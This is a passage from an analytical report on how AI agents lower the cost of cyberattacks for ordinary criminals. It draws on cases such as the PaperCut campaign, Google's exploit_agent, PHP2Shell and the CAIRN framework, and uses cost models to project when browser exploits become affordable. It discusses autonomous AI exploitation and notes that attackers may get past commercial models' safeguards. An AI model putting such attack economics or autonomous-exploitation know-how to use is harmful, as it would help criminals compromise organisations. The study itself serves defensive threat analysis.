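The attackers in two other cases probably also had financial motives. Check Point Research describes a single operator who used AI to help compromise nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Investigators recovered a forensic record of that attack, so the evidence that AI was used doesn't depend on an AI company's claims. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who got into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined a coding chatbot, a prompt and written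 instructions into a framework that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The framework handled technical problems without an operator. This case is good evidence that AI acted autonomously after a break-in, but not that it built an exploit.

Attackers may not have to pay for the AI. *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA* (Lazzaroni, 2026) cites Mandiant cases in which criminals took over other people's AI accounts and ran up bills of more than $100,000 in a day. Someone with $10,000 and a stolen account can therefore spend far more on failed attempts than the definition of an ordinary attacker allows.

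### PaperCut before agents

Criminals attacked PaperCut widely before agents could help them. Its maker fixed two earlier flaws in March 2023, and attackers began exploiting them about five weeks later, in mid-April. ITPro's *Microsoft links PaperCut server attacks to Cl0p, LockBit ransomware* identifies one attacker as Lace Tempest, an established criminal group that spread the Cl0p ransomware. According to Patch Day Alert's *PaperCut's other bug just became a ransomware vector again*, a gang called Bl00dy used the flaws against schools, and Iranian state hackers also used them.

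SC Media notes that attackers were already exploiting the 2026 flaws when PaperCut released the fixes. Someone had found the flaws before the agents' campaign began, and there is no public evidence of whether AI helped. By the usual measure, the delay in 2026 was less than zero, and the agents did not cause that, so the drop from five weeks to four days does not show that AI cut the delay.

The delay also depends on when criminals take an interest. Skilled attackers could perhaps have built the 2023 exploit in a few days if they had started at once. The four hours between the empty workspace and the first victim are better evidence of what AI changed, because they measure how long the work took. Fewer people may also have been involved. The attackers in 2023 included several organised gangs, whereas in 2026 a single actor reached 395 organisations.

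The PaperCut campaign doesn't show whether AI works more like a packaged tool or like skilled labour, because criminals already knew PaperCut was worth attacking, and Metasploit had an exploit for the new flaws before the campaign ended.

### A framework with no human in the loop

On November 16, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system, which Google's analysts call exploit_agent, that seems to need less human help than the PaperCut campaign did. Its agents watched for updates to widely used software, compared the code before and after each fix, inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it. They used leading commercial models and models running on the attackers' own machines. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google believes no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

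Google found both the framework's code and victims' data on a server, which is good evidence that the framework existed and that its users had real victims. The data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Lazzaroni points out that Google doesn't confirm that all of these sites were compromised. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and exploring networks, so the stolen data doesn't by itself prove that an AI-built exploit let the attackers in. Google also found that the framework had analysed Spectra, a WordPress add-on, but that doesn't prove it found a usable flaw there.

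The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Google calls them Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but does not name a group or government. One file had a comment instructing the user to enter account keys there for "auto-exploitation" instead of pasting them into a chat. Its author may have expected other people to use the system, although a coding assistant could easily have written the same comment. If somebody published or rented out such a framework, an ordinary attacker could skip most of the setup.

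Attackers can already use free agent frameworks. Otto reports that Google saw two of them, CAIRN and PentAGI, in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on targets across Asia. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), an October report on agent frameworks in real intrusions, covers another, ARTEX. In one campaign, attackers got deep into a victim's systems in 15 minutes, according to Lazzaroni, and ARTEX once produced 27 recorded events in 23 seconds while testing what its stolen access allowed. Defenders can easily notice such bursts, and Google says the tools still make mistakes.

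None of this shows that beginners are using the frameworks. Some of the activity looks like espionage, and SecurityWeek reports that a Chinese state-linked group has been experimenting with its own automated system for exploitation and the steps that follow. Google expects use of the frameworks to spread because they are easy to set up and to extend with new exploits. Google sells protection against such attacks and stands to gain from that forecast, but the frameworks are in fact easy to use, and anyone can download them for free.

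The evidence is thinner for new flaws. In May, Google (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believes AI helped to build. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding it first. Google's belief that AI helped is an expert judgement, which is much weaker evidence than the working notes from the PaperCut campaign.

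Google also counted 22 zero-days in use by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI may well have contributed to that rise, but the count doesn't show who built the exploits, and it would also rise if defenders got better at noticing attacks.

### PHP2Shell and the exploits that didn't work

PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. On October 21, 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that together could let an outsider run commands on a server. AI had helped experts show how dangerous the pair was. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said the most advanced AI models had made it much easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit, according to *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (Cross, 2026).

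On October 22, Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and only about a million on fixed ones (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Within days, people had published hundreds of supposed exploits. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them.

Dozens of experts told Greig that none of the attempts they knew of had succeeded by October 23. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then withdrew the report. Many of the published exploits worked only on machines set up for testing, because ordinary servers load programs at unpredictable places in memory, a defence that had also frustrated amateurs using Metasploit two decades earlier. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, built an exploit that got past this defence, but described the work as "far from trivial".

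*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon saw someone try to exploit PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the fixes. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). The date shows that someone outside the disclosure process may have known about the flaws, but not that the person had a working exploit or that AI was involved.

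Early reports were also confusing because companies used "exploitation" to mean different things. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that some seemed to mean careful attacks by skilled, probably state-backed groups, while others were counting every attempt to use a published exploit that couldn't work. The evidence he had seen matched the second description.

Confirmed attacks followed. On October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Skilled attackers had broken in, but large numbers of less skilled ones apparently had not.

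Disclosed flaws in server software vary greatly in how hard they are to exploit. The PaperCut flaws let an attacker misuse features the program already had, and such exploits usually work the same way on every server. PHP2Shell is harder because the attacker must corrupt memory in a program whose layout differs between machines. GLM-5.3 had been free to download for almost two months by then. Either few attackers used it well, or the public tests made it look more useful to ordinary attackers than it was. If someone later published a working exploit, attacks would become much easier for everyone else, as happened with EternalBlue.

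### Attacks were speeding up before agents could help

Mandiant, which Google owns, estimates the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first known attack on it. People often cite this statistic as evidence that AI has transformed hacking. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026*, the average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to about minus seven days in 2025, which means that the first known attack came, on average, about a week before disclosure.

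Most of the fall came too early for AI agents to explain it, because agents that reliably built difficult exploits arrived only in 2026. The average had dropped to 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and to five days in 2023. That was 58 days of the eventual 70-day fall, or 83%.

A change in the mix of attacks can also lower the average without anyone working faster. Suppose attackers exploit some flaws an average of 40 days before disclosure and the rest an average of 30 days after it. If z is the share they exploit early, the overall average is

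30(1 − z) − 40z = 30 − 70z

Raising z from 36% to 53% lowers the average from about five days to about minus seven. The average falls because zero-days make up more of the total, even though nobody has become quicker at turning a fix into an exploit. Until recently, zero-day exploits were built mostly by governments, surveillance companies and the best-equipped gangs, so a falling average may be weak evidence about ordinary attackers.

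A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for a year or more can make the average negative, even if attackers usually strike after a fix exists. GreyNoise cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploited 29% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 on or before the day of publication, and the rest later.

Ordinary criminals did become faster, however. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* says that the time between disclosure and mass exploitation fell from weeks to days, and that criminals were installing coin-mining software within about 48 hours after one 2025 flaw was disclosed. In 2017, coin miners started using EternalBlue 18 days after it leaked. Published exploits, automatic scanning and a well-organised criminal market could have produced that change without AI. The 2026 figures will be the first that could show a large effect from agents, and they will be easier to interpret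 if Mandiant separates zero-days from flaws that attackers exploited only after a fix was available.

Google says it doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", although attackers were using AI for research, deception and writing malware. Malicious emails started only 6% of the intrusions its Mandiant unit investigated that year, as criminals turned to stolen login tokens and to talking people into giving up access by telephone.

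### What criminals don't need, and what investigators don't see

Many criminals have little reason to build exploits. Patch Day Alert describes how an affiliate of the Medusa ransomware group returned to one of the 2023 PaperCut flaws three years after it was fixed. This attacker often goes from first access to running ransomware in under a day. The case fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that attackers tend to keep using old exploits. AI-built exploits might therefore become cheap some time before most criminals bother to use them.

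According to Blackpoint Cyber's *The Script Kiddie Shortcut*, leaked conversations from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen show that members used AI to write and repair code, research technical questions and prepare documents, but didn't let it direct attacks. The gang is more organised than an ordinary attacker, so it may have less need of an agent that does everything. But it also has more money and experience, so its members would probably have been among the first to notice if agents had already been the easiest way to make a profit.

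But investigators certainly miss some attacks. They know so much about the PaperCut campaign because GreyNoise was already watching the attacker's address and because the attacker left a folder open. An attacker who used an unwatched address and left no folder open could have run the same campaign without anyone learning that AI was involved. An exploit usually looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model wrote it.

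AI companies can monitor how customers use their models, but that won't reveal attackers who run an open-weight model themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code for espionage, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Check Point Research says that Anthropic detected the campaign only by monitoring its own service, and that independent researchers disputed the report because it included no technical evidence they could check. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have seen the attacker's requests.

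Observers can also attribute attacks to AI when none was used. Speed is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary scripts were attacking thousands of computers in minutes long before language models existed. The notes recovered in the PaperCut case, the code of exploit_agent and the forensic record from Mexico are much better evidence. Known cases probably understate the total, but there is no good way to estimate by how much, because the attackers easiest to catch are careless ones, who are least like those who escape.

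### Use against the five targets

In the table, an ordinary attacker can be an experienced criminal with a small budget and a public model, and autonomous exploitation can include a little human supervision. If the attacker had to be a complete beginner who only chooses the goal, both entries marked "observed" would change to "suspected".

| Target | Use by ordinary attackers | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
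| Disclosed flaw in an exposed server | Observed | The PaperCut campaign |
| Browser attack from a fix that has not reached users | Unseen | Researchers' tests only |
| New flaw in widely used software, with an exploit | Suspected | The zero-day exploit that Google reported in May |
| Control of a whole network | Observed, in a few cases | 12 networks in the PaperCut campaign |
| Silent compromise of an up-to-date phone | Unseen | None |

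The third entry could easily be wrong in either direction. Google is confident that AI helped build the exploit, but the attacker may have been far more skilled than an ordinary one. Ordinary attackers may equally be finding new flaws in small products that no security company monitors.

For browsers and phones, a lack of reports is weaker evidence than for servers, because victims may never notice an attack and seldom have it investigated. Still, researchers caught criminals using Coruna and DarkSword, which both worked through a phone's browser. If ordinary attackers had begun using AI-built browser exploits on a similar scale, someone would probably have found one by now.

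## What else must an attacker pay for besides the exploit?

In 2016, two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tried leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where companies keep their code. The script gave them more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the organisations by website popularity and started with the taxi-hailing company Uber, which ranked first. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that they had used only one other login when police arrested them.

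These attackers didn't need an exploit, so a cheaper one wouldn't have helped. In the break-even condition, their F was close to zero. They didn't have enough time for c, the work on each target, and they were arrested, which is the risk R represents. Many of the unused logins may have led to nothing of value, but it is hard to believe that only two of 100,000 were worth trying.

AI agents have made some of the work on each target much cheaper. There is little evidence that they have made it cheaper to avoid detection or launder money, and they may have increased the risk of arrest.

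### Finding victims with something to steal

Attackers could find vulnerable machines cheaply before AI agents existed, because scanning services already listed systems exposed to the internet. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists easy-to-find targets among the attacker's built-in advantages. Finding victims worth attacking is harder. Herley argues that criminals need either attacks that cost little more as the number of targets grows or an efficient way to pick viable targets from a huge population. Uber's attackers chose targets by website popularity, a crude guide to what a company has to steal.

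A model can look closely at each victim's data for less money than a person can. If one break-in in 100 leads to anything valuable, and a person paid $50 an hour spends an hour checking each victim, finding each valuable one costs $5,000. With a model, it would cost $67 at 67 cents per victim, the most that Carlini and colleagues paid to search one Enron employee's email. Most companies have far more to read than one mailbox, which would raise the cost of using either a model or a person.

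NorForge, a consultancy, studied criminals who used CAIRN, one of the free agent frameworks Google has seen in attacks. The criminals had left their control panels open to anyone on the internet. Some of their instructions were as short as "fetch crypto", and the agents found cryptocurrency and credit cards. Sanabria reports that the attacks cost $4.17 per target and about $50 per success, so roughly one in twelve worked. A security tester charging $150 an hour would work for 100 seconds for $4.17.

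Most of the flaws were basic, such as websites that gave out data without requiring a login. Sanabria thinks the operators had almost no technical skill, but they had assembled a harness from tools made for hacking competitions, so they probably weren't complete beginners. At this price, an ordinary attacker with $10,000 could buy about 200 successes. The criminals may have lost money, since their earnings are unknown.

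### Moving through a network without getting caught

AI has also made it cheaper to move from one machine to the rest of a network, at least when the network is badly defended. The agents in the PaperCut campaign took full control of 12 networks, and models have quickly become better at this in tests. One of the tests in an index published by the consultancy Booz Allen is to take over a practice Windows network. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reports that only Anthropic's Mythos did this reliably in the first round, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined it less than a week later. The open-weight GLM-5.2 sometimes succeeded. The index doesn't give costs, and Sanabria assumes that nobody was defending the network.

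The lack of defenders matters because a long intrusion gives them many chances to notice it. If each of 20 steps has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the intruder gets through unnoticed 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 10% per step, that falls to 12%. An agent that is slightly more likely than a skilled person to raise an alarm at each step could therefore succeed far less often, even if it performs every step correctly.

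Speed may make up for some of this, since an agent can finish before anyone reads the alarm. At a small firm where nobody watches the network at night, clumsiness hardly matters. Criminals had also automated one part of avoiding detection, disguising old malware from antivirus software, well before language models could help. But any claim that AI has made it cheaper to avoid detection is a guess, because nobody has published a comparison of how often agents and skilled people get caught on the same defended network.

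### Getting paid and staying free

Models can find things to steal, but someone still has to negotiate a ransom or find a buyer, receive the money, and hide where it came from. Selling access avoids most of that work, and the usual price of $100 to $10,000 per company would more than cover CAIRN's $50 per success. However, those prices are for access to a company's network, and a hacked web shop may be worth much less. Buyers could also become choosier if thousands of new sellers appeared.

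AI has spread slowly through other kinds of crime, which suggests that technical work was often not the main obstacle. Saxe points out in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that criminals have adopted AI only gradually even where it is practically free and needs no special skill, such as in phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or money). Using new exploits on real targets takes more skill and equipment. Saxe's argument is a good reason to doubt a sudden surge in attacks, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years, when agents may handle more of the equipment and planning themselves.

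The risk of arrest grows with the number of victims, so it can act more like a cost per victim than a fixed cost. If each victim adds a 0.1% chance of arrest, an attacker with 10 victims has a 1% chance of getting caught, and one with 500 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). For an attacker who would pay $200,000 to avoid the punishment, the expected cost is about $2,000 with 10 victims and $79,000 with 500. That is $160 to $200 per victim, at least three times what CAIRN's users spent on each success.

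An attacker in a country that rarely prosecutes such crimes may see almost no risk of prosecution. AI has done little to reduce that risk for other attackers. The PaperCut attacker and the CAIRN users all left evidence of their crimes open to the public, and a careless person who uses an agent to attack hundreds of organisations gives investigators hundreds of places to look for mistakes.

### Do attacks still have to pay on average?

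*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, argues that a mass attacker's income depends on everyone's precautions added together, which it calls a "sum-of-effort" defence. Somebody attacking a million people can't study each of them, so they need a method that works well enough across the whole group. A careless person is often safe because too few other people are careless in the same way. The paper therefore rejects, for mass attacks, the common saying that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link, though the saying is true if an attacker will put any amount of effort into one victim.

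An attack still has to be profitable on average, but cheap labour makes far more attacks profitable, as their example of guessing passwords from dogs' names shows. If one person in 1,000 uses their dog's name as a password and has $200 to steal, the average target is worth 20 cents. If finding each name takes $5 of somebody's time, attacking a million people loses $4.8 million. If an agent can find each name for one cent, the same attack makes $190,000.

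An agent also doesn't have to use the same method on every firm. If 1,000 firms each have one of ten weaknesses, in equal numbers, a script that tries one weakness gets into 100 of them. An agent that tries the weaknesses in turn gets into all 1,000, after an average of 5.5 tries per firm. That costs $275,000 at $50 a try, which is beyond most criminals, but $2,750 at 50 cents. At the lower price, attackers can afford to look for each firm's weakness, so a firm is no longer protected by having a different one from other firms.

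Real agents are nowhere near that good. CAIRN failed on about nine targets in ten, even though it could try whatever it found. Cheap labour also doesn't remove the other costs. In the dog's-name example, if the attacker values avoiding punishment at $200,000, a one-in-a-million chance of arrest for each person targeted would cost 20 cents, enough on its own to wipe out the profit. Florêncio and Herley's rule therefore still holds, but it protects people much less when the main cost it relies on is labour.

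### Why attackers ignore most flaws

People in the security industry have long repeated an estimate that attackers exploit about 6% of published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a figure of 1.4%. The two figures measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that exploitation has become rarer.

The 6% is the share of all published flaws that attackers have ever been seen trying to use. VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws first known to be exploited between January and June 2026, many of them older flaws, by the about 35,000 flaws published in those six months. VulnCheck (2026) also found that attackers had used only 1% of the flaws published in 2025 by the end of that year. Estimates also depend on what counts as exploitation. Firms that investigate break-ins put the share ever exploited at only 1% to 2%, according to Root Evidence (2026), a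 security company.

VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws was 1.9% a year earlier. It fell because the number of published flaws has grown much faster than the number exploited, from about 48,000 in all of 2025 to 93,450 by early November 2026. At the pace of early 2026, attackers would start using 990 flaws in a year, 12% more than the 884 VulnCheck recorded in 2025.

Timothée Chauvin, who wrote the LessWrong essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks attackers ignore most flaws because they don't have time to exploit them. In 2025 about 4,000 flaws were rated "critical", the top severity, but the US government added only about 240 to its list of exploited flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also argues that attackers have too little labour to exploit all the flaws that exist. Chauvin applies the same reasoning to small companies, much as Irregular does with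 its idea of attacker scarcity.

The 17-to-1 ratio is too rough to prove much. The government's list includes old flaws and flaws that aren't rated critical, and a critical rating doesn't guarantee that a flaw is easy to exploit. Using VulnCheck's broader count of 884 would lower the ratio to 4.5 to 1.

Allodi and colleagues, who found that attackers keep using old exploits while they work, offer another explanation, which is that attackers need only a few flaws. Building a new exploit costs a lot, while an old one costs very little to keep using. In a simplified form of their model, a new exploit is worth building if

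C < r·M ÷ (λ + δ)

where C is its cost, M the number of machines it reaches that the attacker's existing exploits can't, r the yearly income from each machine, λ the yearly rate at which owners fix the flaw, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. If M is 1,000, r is $10 and λ + δ is 2, the right side is $5,000. The attacker would pay $1,000 for the exploit but not $26,000. If the old exploit already works on all the same machines, M is zero, and even a $1 exploit is a waste of money.

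Allodi and colleagues tested the model on antivirus records from more than a million computers. For each version of a program, attackers nearly always used only one exploit on a large scale. When two attacks on a computer came 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. The clearest exception to the one-exploit pattern was Internet Explorer 7, for which attackers used two. The second was almost a copy of the first, so it took very little work to make. This one case is the closest the data come to testing whether attackers would use an extra exploit if it were free, and they did use it.

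The records date from 2013 or earlier, and the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues doubt that the real shortage was of people able to write exploits, because criminal markets had many competing sellers, but they can't rule it out.

The two explanations predict different things as exploits get cheaper:

| What to watch | If attackers lack time | If attackers need few flaws |
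|---|---|---|
| Flaws used against one version of a program | Many more | Still about one |
| Attacks on obscure programs | Increase quickly | Increase where a new exploit reaches enough new machines |
| Old exploits that still work | Attackers add new ones alongside them | Attackers keep using them and build few others |

The two explanations' predictions differ most when an exploit costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. As the cost C approaches zero, attackers in Allodi and colleagues' model can also use any flaw whenever they like. The two explanations may therefore be hard to tell apart at the $3 that Quantro reports for easy targets.

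Neither explanation has had a fair test yet. VulnCheck's figures show no jump in the share of flaws exploited, which fits Allodi and colleagues better, but the figures stop at the end of June, two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Among exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first known attack fell from 120 days to 80, according to The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (2026), but either explanation could account for that.

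The Uber case suggests that both explanations are partly right, in that attackers use few flaws because a few are enough, and attack few victims because they run out of time. If so, cheap exploits will matter most where old ones have stopped working or never existed, and cheap labour will increase the number of victims more than cheap exploits will.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders can use AI to find flaws first, which would make it more expensive for attackers to find ones they can still exploit. Chauvin points out that defenders and attackers used to examine so little of the world's code that they rarely found the same flaws. If each side independently found 5% of all flaws, defenders would know about only one in 20 of the flaws attackers found. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview and earlier tools have together found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code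 they examined. If attackers searched the same code independently, defenders would already know about roughly three-quarters of the severe flaws they found.

Fixes have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. In November, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with its models. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine by publication.

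Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the same date shows a higher total, with 629 fixes among 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, even if they never answered the report, whereas Garrity counted only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found in their own products and fixed privately. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

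The ledger and the dashboard differ even more on the pace of fixing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. Over about the same period, the dashboard total rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity (2026) noted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even at the dashboard's faster pace of about 26 fixes a week, maintainers would need more than three years to fix everything already reported.

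Some of those reports don't describe flaws that need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that they may include false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, rated six as minor, and have yet to decide on nine. Checking false alarms takes time that maintainers could spend on real flaws.

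If defenders know of 75% of the severe flaws and have fixed 12% of those, they have removed only 9% of the severe flaws an attacker might find. The true share is probably higher, because maintainers tend to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Still, finding flaws faster does little to raise an attacker's costs if most of them stay unfixed.

People are the bottleneck in checking and fixing flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reported that reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. AI can also write fixes, but not yet reliably enough to replace people. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated flaws. The models often blocked one route to a flaw and left others open, or changed how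 the program behaved. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so simpler fixes may go much better.

### Fast updates and machines that never get them

Frequent updates make an exploit a recurring expense. If each of Firefox's weekly updates breaks the attacker's current exploit and a replacement costs $1,000, keeping an exploit that works on up-to-date copies costs $52,000 a year. An ordinary attacker's $10,000 would last ten weeks. The attacker also loses part of each week to building the replacement, which took Epoch AI's agent at least 12 hours.

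Whether building exploits faster helps an attacker depends on how quickly people install fixes. The table assumes that users update at a steady rate, as Allodi and colleagues do in their model. It compares an exploit that takes one day to build with one that takes 22 days, the median for the human professionals in RAND's study.

| Half of users update within | Still vulnerable after 1 day | Still vulnerable after 22 days | Gain from the faster exploit |
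|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 91% | 11% | 8 times as many targets |
| 43 days | 98% | 70% | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 99.9% | 98% | Almost none |

The middle row is close to how companies behave. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that the median time to install a fix is 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Slow human attackers could already reach most such companies, so AI helps mainly by lowering the price of the exploit. Speed matters much more against browsers, because most users have already updated by the time a person who takes three weeks has a working exploit.

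Attackers may not wait for a fix to be released. Willison (2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, as saying that somebody was probing a website for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for discussion. A probe is not a successful attack, and nobody knows who sent these or whether AI was involved. But projects that discuss their fixes in public can no longer count on having a few days to prepare a release before someone starts looking for the flaw.

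Some machines never get updates. Chauvin notes that many connected devices and industrial systems are too old to update or are no longer supported by the software's maker. Updating others risks breaking something important. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, adds that the software in such devices tends to be of much lower quality.

In *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an engineer with more than 20 years in industrial and corporate security calls the difficulty of finding flaws in this equipment "accidental armor". It protected machines that their owners couldn't fix. AI is removing that protection, and no update will restore it, so owners have to keep the machines off the internet or replace them. Many of these devices are still worth little to a thief, but that won't protect them from someone who wants to cause damage.

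## What dates does the projection give?

An ordinary attacker gains a new ability in three stages. Someone shows that the best available model can do the job, an open-weight model catches up, and the cost falls to what the attacker can spend. Adding up the waits gives a date:

date = first frontier demonstration + open-weight lag + log(C/B) ÷ log(g) years

C is the cost of succeeding with the first open-weight model that can do the job, B is the attacker's budget, and g is the factor by which the cost falls each year. If C is $40,000 and B is $10,000, the cost has to fall fourfold. That takes 6.5 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's average, or 10.3 months if they fall 5-fold, a more cautious estimate. If C is already below B, the last term would be negative, so it counts as zero, because a low price can't help anyone before the model exists.

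The lag is about five months for building exploits and up to eight months for long intrusions. Some attackers will have these capabilities sooner by getting past a commercial model's safeguards or stealing an account with approved access. Others will take longer because the formula covers only the exploit or the intrusion, and they must also find victims, collect money and avoid arrest.

### Firefox, with and without the setup

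The first two terms need no forecast for Firefox, because an open-weight model has already broken into it. In October 2026, the model fees for one attack were $1,000, a tenth of an ordinary attacker's budget. Someone with only $1,000 could have afforded one attack if they had a finished setup. Someone with $100 has to wait for the fees to fall tenfold, until around September 2027 if g is 13 or March 2028 if g is 5.

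However, few attackers have a finished setup, and Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on its setup. The table shows what each attacker pays for a first exploit if several share that cost, and roughly when each attacker's total falls to $10,000 or less.

| Attackers sharing the setup | Each pays | Affordable if g = 13 | Affordable if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101,000 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
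| 5 | $21,000 | February 2027 | April 2027 |
| 12 | $9,333 | October 2026 | October 2026 |
| Free setup | $1,000 | October 2026 | October 2026 |

An attacker working alone waits almost exactly as long as the one with $100, because both need the cost to fall about tenfold. Twelve attackers sharing the cost don't have to wait. They needn't know one another, since one group could pay for the setup and rent it out, as exploit kit developers did.

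These dates assume that the setup gets cheaper as fast as the exploits, which may not happen. If the cost of the setup only halved each year, a lone attacker would have to wait until early 2030. But if somebody published a working setup, the wait would end that day.

The $1,000 price is also uncertain, because Mozilla has since fixed the second flaw that the latest attacks relied on. If that raised the cost of an exploit to $20,000, an attacker with a free setup would have to wait until about February 2027 if g is 13, or April 2027 if g is 5. If GLM-5.3 can easily find another flaw like it, $1,000 is still about right.

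### Chrome

GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, but people using stronger models have succeeded, with less and less human effort. In about April 2026, a researcher at the security company Hacktron had Claude Opus attack the chat program Discord's built-in copy of Chrome, which was nine major versions out of date. The exploit cost $2,283 in model fees and took about 20 hours of human help. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes an exploit chaining five flaws that worked reliably by early June, after three months of part-time work by people using several AI tools.

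Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, reports that XBOW took six days in August to build an exploit chain that let a web page in an ordinary Chrome tab run programs on the computer. XBOW's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale, and the model fees were roughly $40,000. Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build such a chain. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for the chain.

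That attack wasn't autonomous, though. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, questioned the results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. An ordinary attacker couldn't have done that, even with the same model and enough money.

The closest thing to an autonomous demonstration came on October 27. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attack chains built with an unreleased research model. In one, a single visit to a web page let the attacker run programs on a Mac with an ordinary copy of Chrome. The model combined four flaws, and Anthropic says it needed little human involvement. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't break down what people did at each step, so outsiders can't check how much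 they were involved. Google's release notes credit Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes, which lets outsiders confirm that the flaws were real.

An open-weight model that can do the same would arrive between late March and late June 2027, assuming a lag of five to eight months from October 27, 2026. When an ordinary attacker could afford the attack depends on C, and the best available guide to C is XBOW's $40,000. Starting from that price, the cost would fall to $10,000 between October 2027 (a five-month lag, with g at 13) and May 2028 (an eight-month lag, with g at 5).

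The cost could well be lower by then. XBOW paid its $40,000 in August 2026, and at Epoch's average rate of price decline, the same work would cost about $7,900 by late March 2027. GLM-5.3 also built exploits on the ExploitGym benchmark for about a quarter or less of GPT-5.6 Sol's price. But XBOW's experts presumably saved money by stopping unpromising searches that a beginner's agents would have continued. A reasonable range for Chrome is therefore March 2027 to May 2028. The early date requires the first capable open-weight model to cost $10,000 or less per success, and the whole range assumes that the attacker can get a ready-made setup.

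An open-weight model might already be good enough. Ament and colleagues noted in October that early benchmark results suggested Kimi K3.1 Pro might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4. A successful attack on Chrome with that model would replace the projection with an observed date.

### New flaws, networks and phones

Anthropic's Chrome chain used new flaws rather than published fixes, so the same range applies to finding and exploiting a new flaw in a leading browser. Another of the five chains gave full control of a Linux server over the network without a login or a click from any user, but it works only if the server uses a networking feature called multipath TCP. Based on the same lag, an open-weight model would match this chain between March and June 2027, but without a price we cannot estimate how much longer it would take to become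 affordable.

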